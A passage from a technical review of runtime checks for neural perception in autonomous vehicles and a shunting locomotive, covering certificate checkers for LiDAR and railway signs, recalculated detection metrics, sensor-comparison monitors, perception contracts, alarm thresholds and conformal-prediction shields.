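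Perception Simplex is therefore verifiable and, under its stated constraints, sensitive, but it is weak on tolerance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier design can reduce performance substantially even when the neural networks make no mistakes, and that its only response is a full stop. The new design first gives the learned planner the constraint it violated and lets it propose another action. The safety layer overrides the planner only if the second proposal also fails. The safety layer may also use the learned lane detector, under conditions meant to keep the detector's faults from weakening the original guarantee.

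So the three demands conflict, as Jackson and colleagues claim, but for LiDAR a monitor without a certificate can come closer to meeting them than they suggest. The case for a certificate is much stronger with cameras. A single pixel, unlike a LiDAR point, gives no information about the surroundings by itself. A simple program cannot find a signal in a picture of a shunting yard and can check one only if another program shows it where to look.

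### Lane lines and whole scenes

Jackson and colleagues also built a certificate for lane lines in camera images. It contains the image, two curves for the edges of the lane, and the data needed to convert between the camera's view and a view from above. The checker tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on an American motorway. It then highlights edges and bright areas in the image and tests whether they match the curves.

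The team ran this checker on recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance program, and it caught several wrong lane lines. It also rejected correct ones where the paint had faded or other cars covered the markings. Each check took 0.18 seconds, which the team considers too slow for a real car. The certificate also includes the brightness thresholds for the image test, so the untrusted controller helps set the test it has to pass.

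Bright bands of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like lane lines. To catch this error, the team added LiDAR points from the supposed lines to the certificate, and the checker tested whether they lay on the ground. In a trial with one line of tape on the floor and the other on a raised platform, the checker rejected the pair. But the controller also calculated where the ground was and supplied no evidence for it, so the program that finds the ground stayed in the trusted base. The same would be true of any other program whose output a checker must accept without evidence.

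Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, extended the idea to a whole traffic scene. Their controller sorts the LiDAR points into objects, and the checker applies five tests. The points of each object must lie close together and move at similar velocities, every cell of a grid in front of the car must contain a point, points labelled as ground must be at ground level, and no object may be within the stopping distance. The team has tried the checker on four simulated scenarios. One resembles the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. In that scenario, the checker called for emergency braking when a bicycle crossed the road.

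These certificates rely only on readings that are present. This rule makes it possible to certify an empty road, because beams that cross free space return readings from farther away. The rule is hard to follow strictly because beams aimed at the sky return nothing, so Guajardo and colleagues enter them as points at infinite distance. A surface that absorbs the beam also returns nothing, and a real system would need some way to tell it from the sky.

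### The railway sign checker

The checker that Roßbach and Leuschel built for the shunting locomotive works on camera images and covers Sh0, Sh1 and a third sign, Wn7, which also permits passage. The two half-circles are at 0 degrees on Sh0, 45 on Sh1 and 90 on Wn7.

The certificate consists of the whole camera image, the class the network assigned and the bounding box, a rectangle around the supposed sign. It contains no proposed action, since the steering system chooses one later. It also has no signature or timestamp, so the checker would accept an old image of a permission signal. In the lane system of Jackson and colleagues, the checker rejects any image more than 0.8 seconds old and stops the car if no certificate arrives within that time. A production version of the railway checker would need similar safeguards.

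The check uses standard functions from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library:

1. Crop the image to the bounding box, resize it to 206 by 206 pixels and convert it to greyscale.
2. Find the contours, which are the outlines of connected shapes, and discard those that are too small or too large.
3. Fit a straight line through each remaining contour and measure its angle to the horizontal.
4. Look for two contours that do not overlap, whose areas and angles each agree to within 20%, and whose angles are both within 18 degrees of the angle expected for the class.

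The checker accepts the certificate if such a pair exists. The permitted ranges are 0 to 18 degrees for Sh0, 27 to 63 for Sh1 and 72 or more for Wn7, so they do not overlap. A perfectly level stop signal can pass as a permission signal only if the measured angle is wrong by at least 27 degrees. One check takes about 0.7 milliseconds on a desktop processor, while the network takes 2 to 8 milliseconds to find the signs.

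### Results on synthetic images

No public set of railway images contains these signs, so Roßbach and Leuschel generated their test data. They altered a small number of sign pictures with noise, blur, scaling, mirroring and brightness changes, and pasted one to four into each frame of video from a train's cab. This produced 45,472 images with 74,935 signs. They ran three sizes of the object detector YOLOv8 on these images and passed every detection to the checker. The counts of refused detections below are the published totals before the check minus those after it.

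| YOLOv8 model | Correct detections | Refused by the checker | Wrong detections | Accepted by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40,563 | 7,661 (18.9%) | 17,440 | 1 |
| Small | 49,052 | 9,209 (18.8%) | 3,044 | 1 |
| Medium | 41,598 | 3,805 (9.1%) | 10,135 | 0 |

The checker accepted only 2 of 30,619 wrong detections, but it also refused between 9% and 19% of the correct ones. The wrong detections are less independent than their number suggests, because all the signs come from a few original pictures.

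The refusal rates are also uncertain because the evaluation counts a detection as correct whenever its class matches that of the nearest sign in the image, however badly the box fits. A detection can count as correct even if its box cuts off half of the sign or surrounds a bush. Some refusals of such detections may therefore be right, and a detector with more accurate boxes might have fewer refusals.

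### Recalculating recall

Recall is the share of the signs present that the system reports correctly. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. The published recall drops only slightly when the checker is added, but the calculation appears not to count detections the checker refused as misses.

For example, the small model made 52,096 detections, and subtracting these from 74,935 signs leaves 22,839 undetected. The published recall is 49,052 / (49,052 + 22,839), or 0.68, without the checker and 39,843 / (39,843 + 22,839), or 0.64, with it. The second calculation leaves out the 9,209 correct detections that the checker refused, although the locomotive receives no report of those signs. If they count as misses, recall with the checker is 39,843 / 71,891, or 0.55.

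| Model | Recall without checker | With checker, published | With checker, recalculated | F1 without checker | With checker, published | With checker, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Small | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The checker now lowers the F1 score of the small model, the most precise of the three detectors, from 0.79 to 0.71. It still raises the scores of the other two, but by much less than the paper reports.

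The better F1 scores in the 2025 paper seem to come largely from a change in counting. In the first version of the experiment, in 2023, Roßbach and Leuschel tested the checker on 43,638 signs and divided the correct detections by all the signs present, which counts every refusal as a miss. With the checker, the F1 score fell for the nano and small models and rose by 0.01 for the medium one. Applying the same formula to the 2025 counts gives a similar pattern. The score stays at 0.61 for the nano model, falls from 0.77 to 0.69 for the small one and rises from 0.66 to 0.67 for the medium one.

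Roßbach and Leuschel acknowledge that the checker turns correct detections into false negatives, 7,661 of them for the nano model. They add that the checker is meant to prevent dangerous false positives, not to improve the scores.

### Refused stop signals

For a locomotive, the F1 score is the wrong measure because it gives a refused stop signal no more weight than a refused permission signal. The most important figure would be the share of correctly detected stop signals that the checker refuses, but the paper does not report results by class.

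The specification gives some reason to worry about this figure. It requires the angles of the two half-circles to agree to within 20% of the angle itself. At 45 degrees this allows a difference of 9 degrees, so half-circles measured at 40 and 47 degrees pass. On a stop signal the expected angle is 0, so the allowed difference is close to 0 as well. Half-circles measured at 2 and 3 degrees fail, although both are nearly level, and if one is measured at exactly 0, the other must be too.

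This may explain some of the refusals, and if so, those refusals would mostly involve stop signals. This is only an inference from the formula, but counting the refusals for each class would be an easy test. A fixed tolerance of, say, 5 degrees would be a simple remedy, since it would work equally well at every angle.

Another option is to check only the reports that let the locomotive move. The steering system could obey every reported Sh0 without a certificate and require one only for Sh1 and Wn7. The checker could then never suppress a stop signal. However, the locomotive would halt more often, and with a detector as error-prone as the nano model, it might halt too often to be useful.

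### What an accepted certificate proves

An accepted certificate shows that the image meets the specification, but not that it contains a sign. The conditions above don't test whether the contours are half-circles, so two level bars of equal size would pass as a stop signal, and two bars at 45 degrees would pass as permission to drive. The paper includes an image that meets all the conditions for Sh0 but does not show that signal. According to the paper, a tolerance below 8 degrees would have excluded it. A stricter tolerance would also reject more real signs.

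The certificate shows that the box contains a permission signal, but not that the signal applies to the locomotive's own track. A shunting yard has many parallel tracks, and an image can contain several signals. Roßbach and Leuschel's 2023 paper explicitly leaves out the selection of the relevant signal. The LiDAR certificate has a similar limitation, since a paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same hole.

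The specification can also contain mistakes. As printed, the size conditions compare the area of a contour with the height and width of the image. In an image of 206 by 206 pixels, this would limit each contour to an area of 21 to 62 pixels. A half-circle with an area of 62 pixels has a radius of about 6 pixels, far too small for a sign that fills the box. The program presumably uses a more suitable condition, since it accepts most of the signs. But a proof that it follows the printed specification would either fail or establish the wrong property.

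Roßbach and Leuschel have not yet attempted such a proof. Many programs have used OpenCV's contour detection and line fitting for years, but nobody has verified them, so the proof would have to assume that they work correctly. The trusted base is therefore considerably larger than the 32 lines of the LiDAR checker.

Most importantly, the checker cannot help with signs the detector misses, and the three models missed at least 23% to 31% of the signs. The artificial images were deliberately difficult, so a real detector should miss fewer. The checker also rejects some detections, which increases the number of missing signs by 45% for the nano model, 40% for the small one and 16% for the medium one. Gruteser and colleagues run the checker as an optional step after each detection in a simulated shunting yard, where other parts of the system have to deal with all the missing signs.

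### Certificates of the best fit

Some perception tasks have an exact specification, such as pose estimation, which determines the position and orientation of a known object. The program matches points on a stored model to points in the sensor data and looks for the rotation and shift that bring the two sets closest together. Search methods can settle on a pose that is better than all similar ones but still far from the best. Luca Carlone's group at MIT develops algorithms that supply a certificate that no better pose exists.

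The simplest case is when all the matches are right and only the rotation is unknown. A rotation can be written as a vector q of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. The total squared error is qᵀQq, where Q is a 4 by 4 matrix calculated from the matched points. Suppose a program proposes a rotation with error c. However the program found it, the checker can compute Q − cI, where I is the identity matrix, and test whether this matrix has a negative eigenvalue. If it has none, then pᵀQp ≥ c for every rotation p, so no rotation fits better.

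This small problem is also easy to solve directly, so the certificate saves little work. It becomes useful when some of the matches are wrong and the program must decide which to discard, because the number of combinations doubles with every additional match. The algorithms then solve a simplified problem whose minimum is never above the true minimum. If the proposed pose's error equals the simplified problem's minimum, the pose must be the best. If its error is higher, the pose may still be the best, but the certificate cannot prove it.

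Unlike the sign checker, such a checker needs no hand-made description of what an object looks like, and apart from rounding errors it accepts only optimal poses. But the pose that best fits the data can still be wrong. If most of the matches belong to a neighbouring wagon of the same type, the optimal pose is that wagon's, and the certificate for it is valid.

Both kinds of certificate require knowing the object's shape in advance. Sh0 and Sh1 are simple figures that always look the same, and a wagon has a fixed geometry, but a person on the track can stand, crouch or lie under a coat. A LiDAR certificate can still show that the track is clear of anything above a certain size, but a camera network that reports a person needs a monitor that works without certificates.

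## Checking perception when no certificate can be written

A person on the track has no fixed shape that a checker could test for, so engineers look for other signs of error. They can measure how unusual the image is or how confident the network is, compare its output with data from other sensors, or run a simpler detector alongside it. They can also measure the network's errors in advance and build a controller that tolerates them. An alarm means something different in each case and calls for a different response.

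### Unfamiliar images and low confidence

The simplest monitor reads the network's confidence score for each output and raises an alarm when the score is low. Networks are often wrong with high confidence, so researchers have looked for better measures. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image and switches off a random set of its units each time. If the outputs vary widely, the monitor reports low confidence. Another method compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. Both methods need several runs per image, which may take too long on a vehicle's computer.

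Other detectors examine the image rather than the perception network's answer. Some use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds images badly when they are unlike those in its training set, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar scene. Others record the activity inside the perception network during training and raise an alarm when a new image produces a different pattern.

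Such an alarm means that the image is unusual, but the network's output may still be correct. Networks also fail on ordinary images. Ferreira and colleagues cite an accuracy close to 91% for the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The test photographs resemble the training photographs, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss all of the roughly 9% that the classifier gets wrong.

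In an invented example, a locomotive's camera takes 900 ordinary images and 100 foggy ones. The network misreads 81 of the ordinary images (9%) and 40 of the foggy ones (40%). A detector that flags exactly the foggy images detects fog perfectly, but it misses 81 of the network's 121 errors, and the network read 60 of the 100 flagged images correctly.

An earlier benchmark by Ferreira and others showed this problem in practice. They tested monitors for image classifiers on unknown classes, artificial distortions and deliberate attacks. Most of the monitors based on unfamiliarity missed many of the classifiers' mistakes and raised many false alarms when the classifiers were right. Several methods did poorly despite good results in their original papers.

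Combining monitors may work better. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes a simulated aircraft taxiing under the control of a neural network, with four monitors that draw on several sensors, conventional image processing and image reconstruction. In the test data, the monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off. A taxiing aircraft can brake when an alarm sounds, so some false alarms are tolerable.

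### Comparing sensors, modules and moments in time

A camera and a laser scanner work on different physical principles, so they are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied this idea to Apollo, an open-source self-driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo makes separate lists of obstacles from its camera, LiDAR and radar and then merges them into a fourth list. The monitor compares all six pairs of lists in three ways, which gives 18 tests:

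- It counts the obstacles in the area that both lists cover, within 5 metres of a lane. If the numbers differ, one list has missed an obstacle or contains one that does not exist.
- It matches the obstacles in the two lists by distance and reports a fault if two matched obstacles are 2.5 metres or more apart.
- It checks whether matched obstacles have the same class, such as "pedestrian" in both lists.

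Counting alone is a weak test, because the counts still match if the camera misses a person and reports a non-existent one farther away. The position test can catch this error because the two obstacles it pairs are far apart.

The same tests also work on successive lists from one sensor. The monitor shifts each obstacle's position in the previous list, usually less than 30 milliseconds old, by the distance the obstacle should have travelled since then, and checks that the new list still contains it.

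A failed test shows that at least one of the two lists is wrong, but not which one. The monitor therefore looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results. Antonante and colleagues also tried a version that uses probabilities learned from data and one that uses a neural network to interpret the results, which puts a learned component back into the monitor.

Antonante and colleagues tested the monitors in a driving simulator, with scenes such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, at different times of day and in rain and fog. They report that some of their methods identified faults more accurately than simple rules did, and that in realistic scenarios the alarms came early enough to stop the car before an accident. The computation typically took less than 5 milliseconds.

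Many disagreements between sensors, such as one about a parked car far behind the vehicle, do not matter. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare the camera and LiDAR object lists only within a zone calculated from values such as the car's speed and steering angle. They tested this on a model car in a laboratory and assessed the results qualitatively.

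Comparing perception output with a simple sensor is useful for checking where things are. For example, LiDAR distances can confirm that an object stands where the camera reports a signal, but they can't confirm that the signal shows stop.

### How many faults the comparisons can identify

Consider a camera, a LiDAR and a radar that all cover the same stretch of track.

| What is wrong | Camera and LiDAR | Camera and radar | LiDAR and radar |
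|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | differ | differ | agree |
| Radar only | agree | differ | differ |
| Camera and LiDAR, in the same way | agree | differ | differ |

A faulty radar gives the same test results as a camera and a LiDAR that share a fault. If the camera and LiDAR both miss a person whom the radar detects, the explanation with the fewest faults is that the radar is faulty, so a system that accepts this explanation and ignores the radar keeps driving towards the person.

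Antonante and colleagues apply a theorem about computers whose processors test one another. If each test compares two outputs, and two wrong outputs may happen to agree, a monitor with n outputs can identify at most (n − 1)/2 simultaneous faults, and only if it makes enough comparisons. It can therefore identify one fault among three sensors and two among five. With Apollo's four lists, it can identify only one fault of each kind, and the merged list is hardly independent, since it comes from the other three. In their experiments with this method, Antonante and colleagues made an even weaker assumption, that a test may pass whenever something is wrong, and under that assumption the theorem guarantees nothing.

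A locomotive can avoid much of this difficulty by braking at any disagreement, without working out which sensor is at fault. A vehicle that has to keep going on its remaining sensors needs to identify the faulty one. Neither approach helps if all the sensors miss the same person, because then all the tests pass.

For tests that sometimes give the wrong result by chance, the paper derives a statistical limit. With a chosen confidence of 1 − δ, the average number of faults the monitor will misjudge is at most the average on m labelled samples plus

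N√(ln(2/δ)/2m)

where N is the number of possible faults. The Apollo monitor distinguishes 16. With 1,000 samples and δ = 5%, the added term is 0.69 faults per judgement, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 47,000 samples. The samples must also be independent, which successive images from one drive are not.

### The 93.5% detection rate of FAME

A monitor can also test a single detector against a rule about how its output should behave over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework in which engineers write such rules in temporal logic and a program turns them into monitoring code. The paper's example rule requires a network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor needs less than 0.1% as much computing time as the network. According to the paper, the monitor detected 93.5% of critical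 safety violations.

The data come from a simulator and a single network, YOLOv4. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of them. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 79% to 99%.

The choice of faults is a bigger problem than the sample size. Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor tests, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. That rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch errors that don't break the rule. Some of the failures were also mild. In one, the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images while the network still detected the pedestrian.

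The monitor missed two cases because the network had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor applies its rule only to objects that the network labels as pedestrians. It would also miss a pedestrian whom the network never detects. It did catch a pedestrian who disappeared for 12 images in the glare of a low sun, but only because the network had detected that person beforehand. To close the gap, Yang and Wang propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A monitor on a vehicle could not apply this rule, because that would require knowing which objects really are pedestrians. It could, however, raise an alarm when an object's label changes from "pedestrian" to "statue" from one image to the next.

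Yang and Wang report no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs and calculate that the true rate is probably no higher than 3.6% per run. At 3.6%, a shunting locomotive that makes 50 runs a day could average almost two false alarms a day. The paper gives no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult runs without a failure, although false alarms seem most likely in rain and glare.

### A second, simpler detector

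The conventional LiDAR algorithm in Bansal and colleagues' Perception Simplex does not depend on the network noticing the person. Its alarm means that something solid is in the way, which is a much better reason to brake than an unusual image.

With the detection limit from the previous section (y ≥ 0.002x + 0.02, using the same invented constants), the algorithm finds everything at least 7 centimetres high at 25 metres, the stopping distance of the locomotive in the braking example. It would find a person lying on the track, 25 centimetres high, at up to 115 metres, without needing a description of what a person looks like.

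However, the detector treats everything above the limit as an obstacle, including the overhanging grass that troubled ProRail's locomotive and possibly a plastic bag. The guarantee also covers only the conditions in the analysis. For example, if a dark coat absorbs the laser beam, the scanner has no points to group. A railway that uses such a detector therefore has to cut the grass and test the scanner on the materials it will meet.

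### Perception contracts

A controller can tolerate some perception errors. A perception contract limits these errors by giving, for every true state, the set of outputs that perception may produce. The network's outputs must always lie within the contract (conformance), and the controller must keep the system safe whichever permitted output it receives (correctness).

Suppose a locomotive needs 25 metres to stop and its controller brakes when the reported distance to the signal falls to 35 metres. If we ignore the delay between decisions and the contract allows the reported distance to exceed the true distance by at most 8 metres, the locomotive starts braking at least 27 metres from the signal and stops in time. If the error can reach 12 metres, braking may start only 23 metres away, and the locomotive overruns the signal. Engineers can prove that the locomotive stops in time under the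 contract without analysing the network, but they can check whether the network meets the contract only by comparing its outputs with measured distances.

A monitor cannot test the contract directly during operation because the true distance is unknown. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* solves this by reversing the contract to get a range of possible true distances from each report. If a report can be up to 8 metres too long or 5 metres too short, a reported 40 metres means a true distance between 32 and 45 metres. The controller then acts as if the true distance were 32 metres, the most dangerous value in the range. The range is similar to a prediction set, which contains the true state with a chosen probability.

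The paper proves that this keeps the system safe if the range always contains the true state and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. When perception becomes unreliable, the range widens and the vehicle drives more cautiously, so no alarm is necessary.

The study tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another car and stay in its lane. It combined three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely when it used the true distances from the simulator. When it used camera-based networks instead, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and hit the car ahead or left its lane in the remaining 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73%) safe.

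The corrected cars took 2.8% longer on average (range 1.0% to 5.2%) than cars with the same controllers and perfect perception. Perfect perception is the baseline because a crashed car has no completion time. The delay hardly varied with the weather, which is surprising because the method should be more cautious in fog.

### Why the correction failed in 12 scenarios

The range in this study was the spread of answers from a Bayesian neural network, which gives slightly different answers each time it runs. The team trained the network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and camera-based estimates from three hours of simulated driving. The contract is therefore a learned component and part of the trusted base. On new test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

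The paper attributes the 12 failures to the remaining cases, because in each failed scenario the true state lay outside the range at some point and the proof did not apply. This is correct but probably incomplete. If the range misses the true state about one time in eleven, a drive with hundreds of estimates will almost certainly include some misses, so the 33 successful drives probably had them too.

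The controller also seems to matter. In bad weather, the correction saved 6 of 15 scenarios with the first controller, 12 with the second and all 15 with the third. The third may leave more room for error, or it may steer the car into fewer situations that the Bayesian network handles badly. The risk score used to pick the most dangerous state may also be a cause, because the team chose its weights by trial. To find out, someone would have to count the misses in the successful drives and measure how far the true state lay outside the range.

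### Setting an alarm threshold

Monitors based on confidence or unfamiliarity produce a score, and an engineer has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Engineers usually do this by running the monitor on labelled recordings and counting the missed errors and false alarms at several thresholds.

The table shows this for an invented monitor and 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The scores follow a normal distribution, and wrong outputs score two standard deviations higher on average than correct ones. The threshold is the number of standard deviations above the average score of the correct outputs.

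| Threshold | Missed errors (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 1.64 | 36 | 495 | 11% |
| 2.33 | 63 | 99 | 27% |
| 3.09 | 86 | 10 | 58% |

No threshold in the table gives both few missed errors and few false alarms, even though this monitor has a high AUROC of 0.92. Researchers often report this metric, which is the probability that a wrong output scores higher than a correct one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

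The best threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless stop. If a missed error is as bad as 50 needless stops, the threshold of 1.64 does the least total harm, equivalent to 36 × 50 + 495 = 2,295 needless stops. If a missed error is only as bad as 10 needless stops, 2.33 is better.

### When errors are rare

Suppose engineers improve the network until only 1 output in 10,000 is wrong, and the monitor stays the same. A million outputs then contain 100 errors. At a threshold of 2.33, the monitor detects 37 of them but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 270 is real. Even at 3.09, about 1 in 70 is real. If a missed error is as bad as 50 needless stops, switching the monitor off and missing all 100 errors is as bad as 5,000 needless stops, and running it at any threshold in the table is worse.

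A collision with a person is far worse than 50 needless stops. If a collision is counted as 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the lowest of the four thresholds is the best, but it produces one false alarm for every six or seven outputs. A locomotive that stopped each time would hardly move, so this monitor is not good enough to control the brakes alone.

A milder response, such as slowing down, makes each false alarm less disruptive. The system can also wait for several alarms in a row before responding. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, three in a row would occur by chance about once in 8,000 images if errors were independent across images, but glare or fog affects many images in succession, so the real improvement is smaller. Waiting also leaves less distance for stopping.

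### Measuring what a monitor achieves

Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system, because many perception errors make no difference to how the system behaves. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp, for example, may not matter, but missing a pedestrian can be fatal. They describe running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then counting the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. Three measures summarise the results: safety gain (the danger the monitor removes), residual hazard (the danger that remains) and availability loss (the useful operation lost because of the monitor).

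The contract study provides all three measures: 33 scenarios saved, 12 still unsafe, and a delay of 2.8% compared with perfect perception. The FAME trials counted alarms without showing what the car would have done in response, so they provide none of these measures. Real roads and tracks also produce situations that simulators lack. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also call for recording real operation and labelling the recordings later, at regular intervals, because the true state is usually unknown at the time.

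### Choosing between these methods and a certificate

A vehicle makes many kinds of perception report, and each needs its own choice. For each report, an engineer can go down this list and take the first method that fits:

1. Use a certificate if a short specification describes what the report claims and sensor readings can show that it holds. A signal with a fixed shape meets this condition.
2. Use a simple second detector if any object in the way is dangerous, whatever it is. The vehicle must then drive slowly enough to stop within the detector's guaranteed range. A person on the track belongs here.
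3. Use a perception contract if the report is a measurement, such as the distance to a wagon, and engineers can bound its error under all the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.
4. Compare sensors if the report is about something that another sensor can observe independently, and brake or slow down when they disagree.
5. If nothing else is available, use a monitor for unfamiliar images or low confidence to reduce speed and to collect images for retraining, but do not let the safety claim depend on it.

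## Telling the shield when perception is doubtful

A shield looks up the allowed actions for a state, but a certificate checker or an alarm shows only that a report is unreliable and doesn't supply a state. When the checker rejects the report "permission signal ahead", the designer has to decide what the shield should look up instead.

The decision matters because a shield's proof assumes perfect perception. In the braking example, if perception reports three cells to the stop signal when there are only two, the shield lets a locomotive at speed 2 hold its speed, although it needs to slow down. One step later the locomotive is at the signal, still at speed 2, and cannot avoid overrunning it.

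### Five ways to pass on a verdict

| What the shield receives after a rejection | If the rejection was false | If the checker falsely accepts a report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the system drops the detection | The signal disappears, as if the network had missed it | The shield uses the wrong state until the next image |
| The last accepted detection | No harm if nothing has changed since, but danger if the signal has returned to stop | The wrong state can last much longer, because each later rejection brings it back |
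| The worst case | A needless stop | The shield uses the wrong state until the next image |
| A set of possible states | More caution than necessary, and sometimes no allowed action | The shield goes wrong if the set leaves out the true state |
| A probability for each state | Somewhat more caution than necessary | The probabilities shift sharply towards the wrong state, though earlier images can limit the shift |

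Dropping the detection is the easiest option to build, and the shunting locomotive uses it. Keeping the last accepted detection takes more work, because the system has to update the distance to the signal as the locomotive moves. At 5 metres per second, a signal 40 metres ahead is 35 metres ahead a second later. A kept detection also needs a time limit, or a permission signal from a minute ago could still let the locomotive pass.

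A designer has to choose a sensible worst case to assume for each kind of report, such as treating every rejected signal report as a stop signal at the signal's position on the map. The literal worst case is useless. For a locomotive at speed 2, it is a distance of 0, where the shield allows no action.

For a signal with two possible meanings, passing the shield a set of possible meanings gives the same result as assuming the worst. After a rejection, the set is {stop, permission}, and the only actions safe for both are those safe at a stop signal. The two approaches differ for quantities such as distance, where the set may contain only two or three neighbouring values.

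Probabilities preserve the most information. In an invented example, a signal is equally likely to show stop or permission, and the network mistakes one for the other 5% of the time. The checker accepts 80% of correct reports and 0.1% of wrong ones. When the network reports permission, the chance that the signal actually shows stop is about 1 in 15,000 if the checker accepts the report and 21% if it rejects it.

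By the same calculation, when the checker rejects a report of a stop signal, there is still a 79% chance that the signal shows stop. A system that drops the report and carries on as if there were no signal will therefore usually be ignoring a correct warning.

Using probabilities can also reduce the effect of a false acceptance. If the chance of a stop signal is 99.9% based on earlier images, and the signal cannot change between images, one falsely accepted report of permission lowers that chance to about 6%. A shield that requires 99% certainty of permission would still stop the locomotive, while one that uses only the latest report would let it pass.

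### Conformal prediction

A neural network usually gives a probability for every possible state, but these probabilities can be badly wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns them into a prediction set, which contains the true state with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration examples.
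2. Give each one a score for how badly the network's output fits the true state. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. For each new image, score every possible state in the same way and output all the states whose score is no higher than the threshold.

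If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its true state is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. This bound holds however good the network is, but a bad network produces large sets.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every state the network assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the network's output for a new image is 55% for a distance of three cells, 40% for two and 5% for four, the prediction set is {2, 3}.

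### The conformal shield

Scarbro and colleagues combine prediction sets with an ordinary shield that assumes perfect perception. Their conformal shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state in the prediction set. When the locomotive is moving at speed 2, the ordinary shield allows it to brake or hold its speed at distance 3, but only to brake at distance 2. If the prediction set is {2, 3}, the conformal shield therefore allows only braking. A shield that used the network's most likely distance, 3, would have let the locomotive hold its speed.

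If the next image gives the set {0, 1, 2}, the conformal shield allows no action, because none is safe at a distance of 0. This is a stuck state even if the true distance is 2 and braking would work. The system could stop, hand over to a person or take another reading, but Scarbro and colleagues don't study these options.

Sets of possible states are harder to handle in steering than in braking. Braking is the best choice for the locomotive at every distance, so uncertainty about the distance only makes it brake earlier. But an aircraft far to the left of a taxiway and pointing left has to turn right, and one far to the right and pointing right has to turn left, so no single action is safe if the set contains both states.

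A complete table for this shield would need an entry for every non-empty set of states, which means 32,767 entries for 15 states. A program can avoid storing them by looking up the allowed actions for each state in the current set and keeping only those allowed in every state.

### The taxiing experiment

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on the task of keeping an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot in a simulator stood in for the aircraft, and its camera supplied 5,500 images. The team used 60% of them to train the network, 10% to tune it, 15% (825 images) for calibration and 15% for testing.

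The model has five positions across the taxiway and three headings, which gives 15 states. At each step the aircraft can go straight, left or right, and in the published model a command has a 10% chance of producing one of the other two movements. A run fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The ordinary shield looks five steps ahead. The team tested it with risk limits λ of 10%, 20% and 30% and coverage levels (1 − α) of 95%, 99% and 99.5%.

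The team evaluated the shield with a probabilistic model instead of driving the robot with the shield switched on. They built the model from counts of how often the network produced each prediction set in each true state, then used the PRISM model checker to calculate the chances of failing, getting stuck and succeeding over up to 30 steps. They did this for a controller that always picks the most dangerous allowed action, one that picks at random and one that picks the safest.

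The paper plots these chances without listing their values. In the plots, higher coverage led to fewer failures but more stuck states. At 95% coverage, the conformal shield generally failed less often and succeeded more often than an ordinary shield, which used the network's single best estimate. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed even less often, but it succeeded less often than the ordinary shield because it frequently got stuck, while the ordinary shield always had an allowed action.

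In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) report results for the conformal shield from a similar test. They used the same network outputs, their own version of the taxiing model, and a trained controller, and simulated 200 runs of 20 steps for each setting.

| Coverage per image | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
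| 99.5% | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

Neither setting would be usable at an airport. With the stricter one, the aircraft is fairly safe if it can stop when it gets stuck, but it would rarely reach the end of the taxiway.

### What coverage per image means for a whole run

The 95% coverage applies to each image separately, so it is consistent with a failure rate of 75%. A single miss can send the aircraft off the taxiway, and if misses are independent, the chance that all 20 prediction sets in a run contain the true state is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

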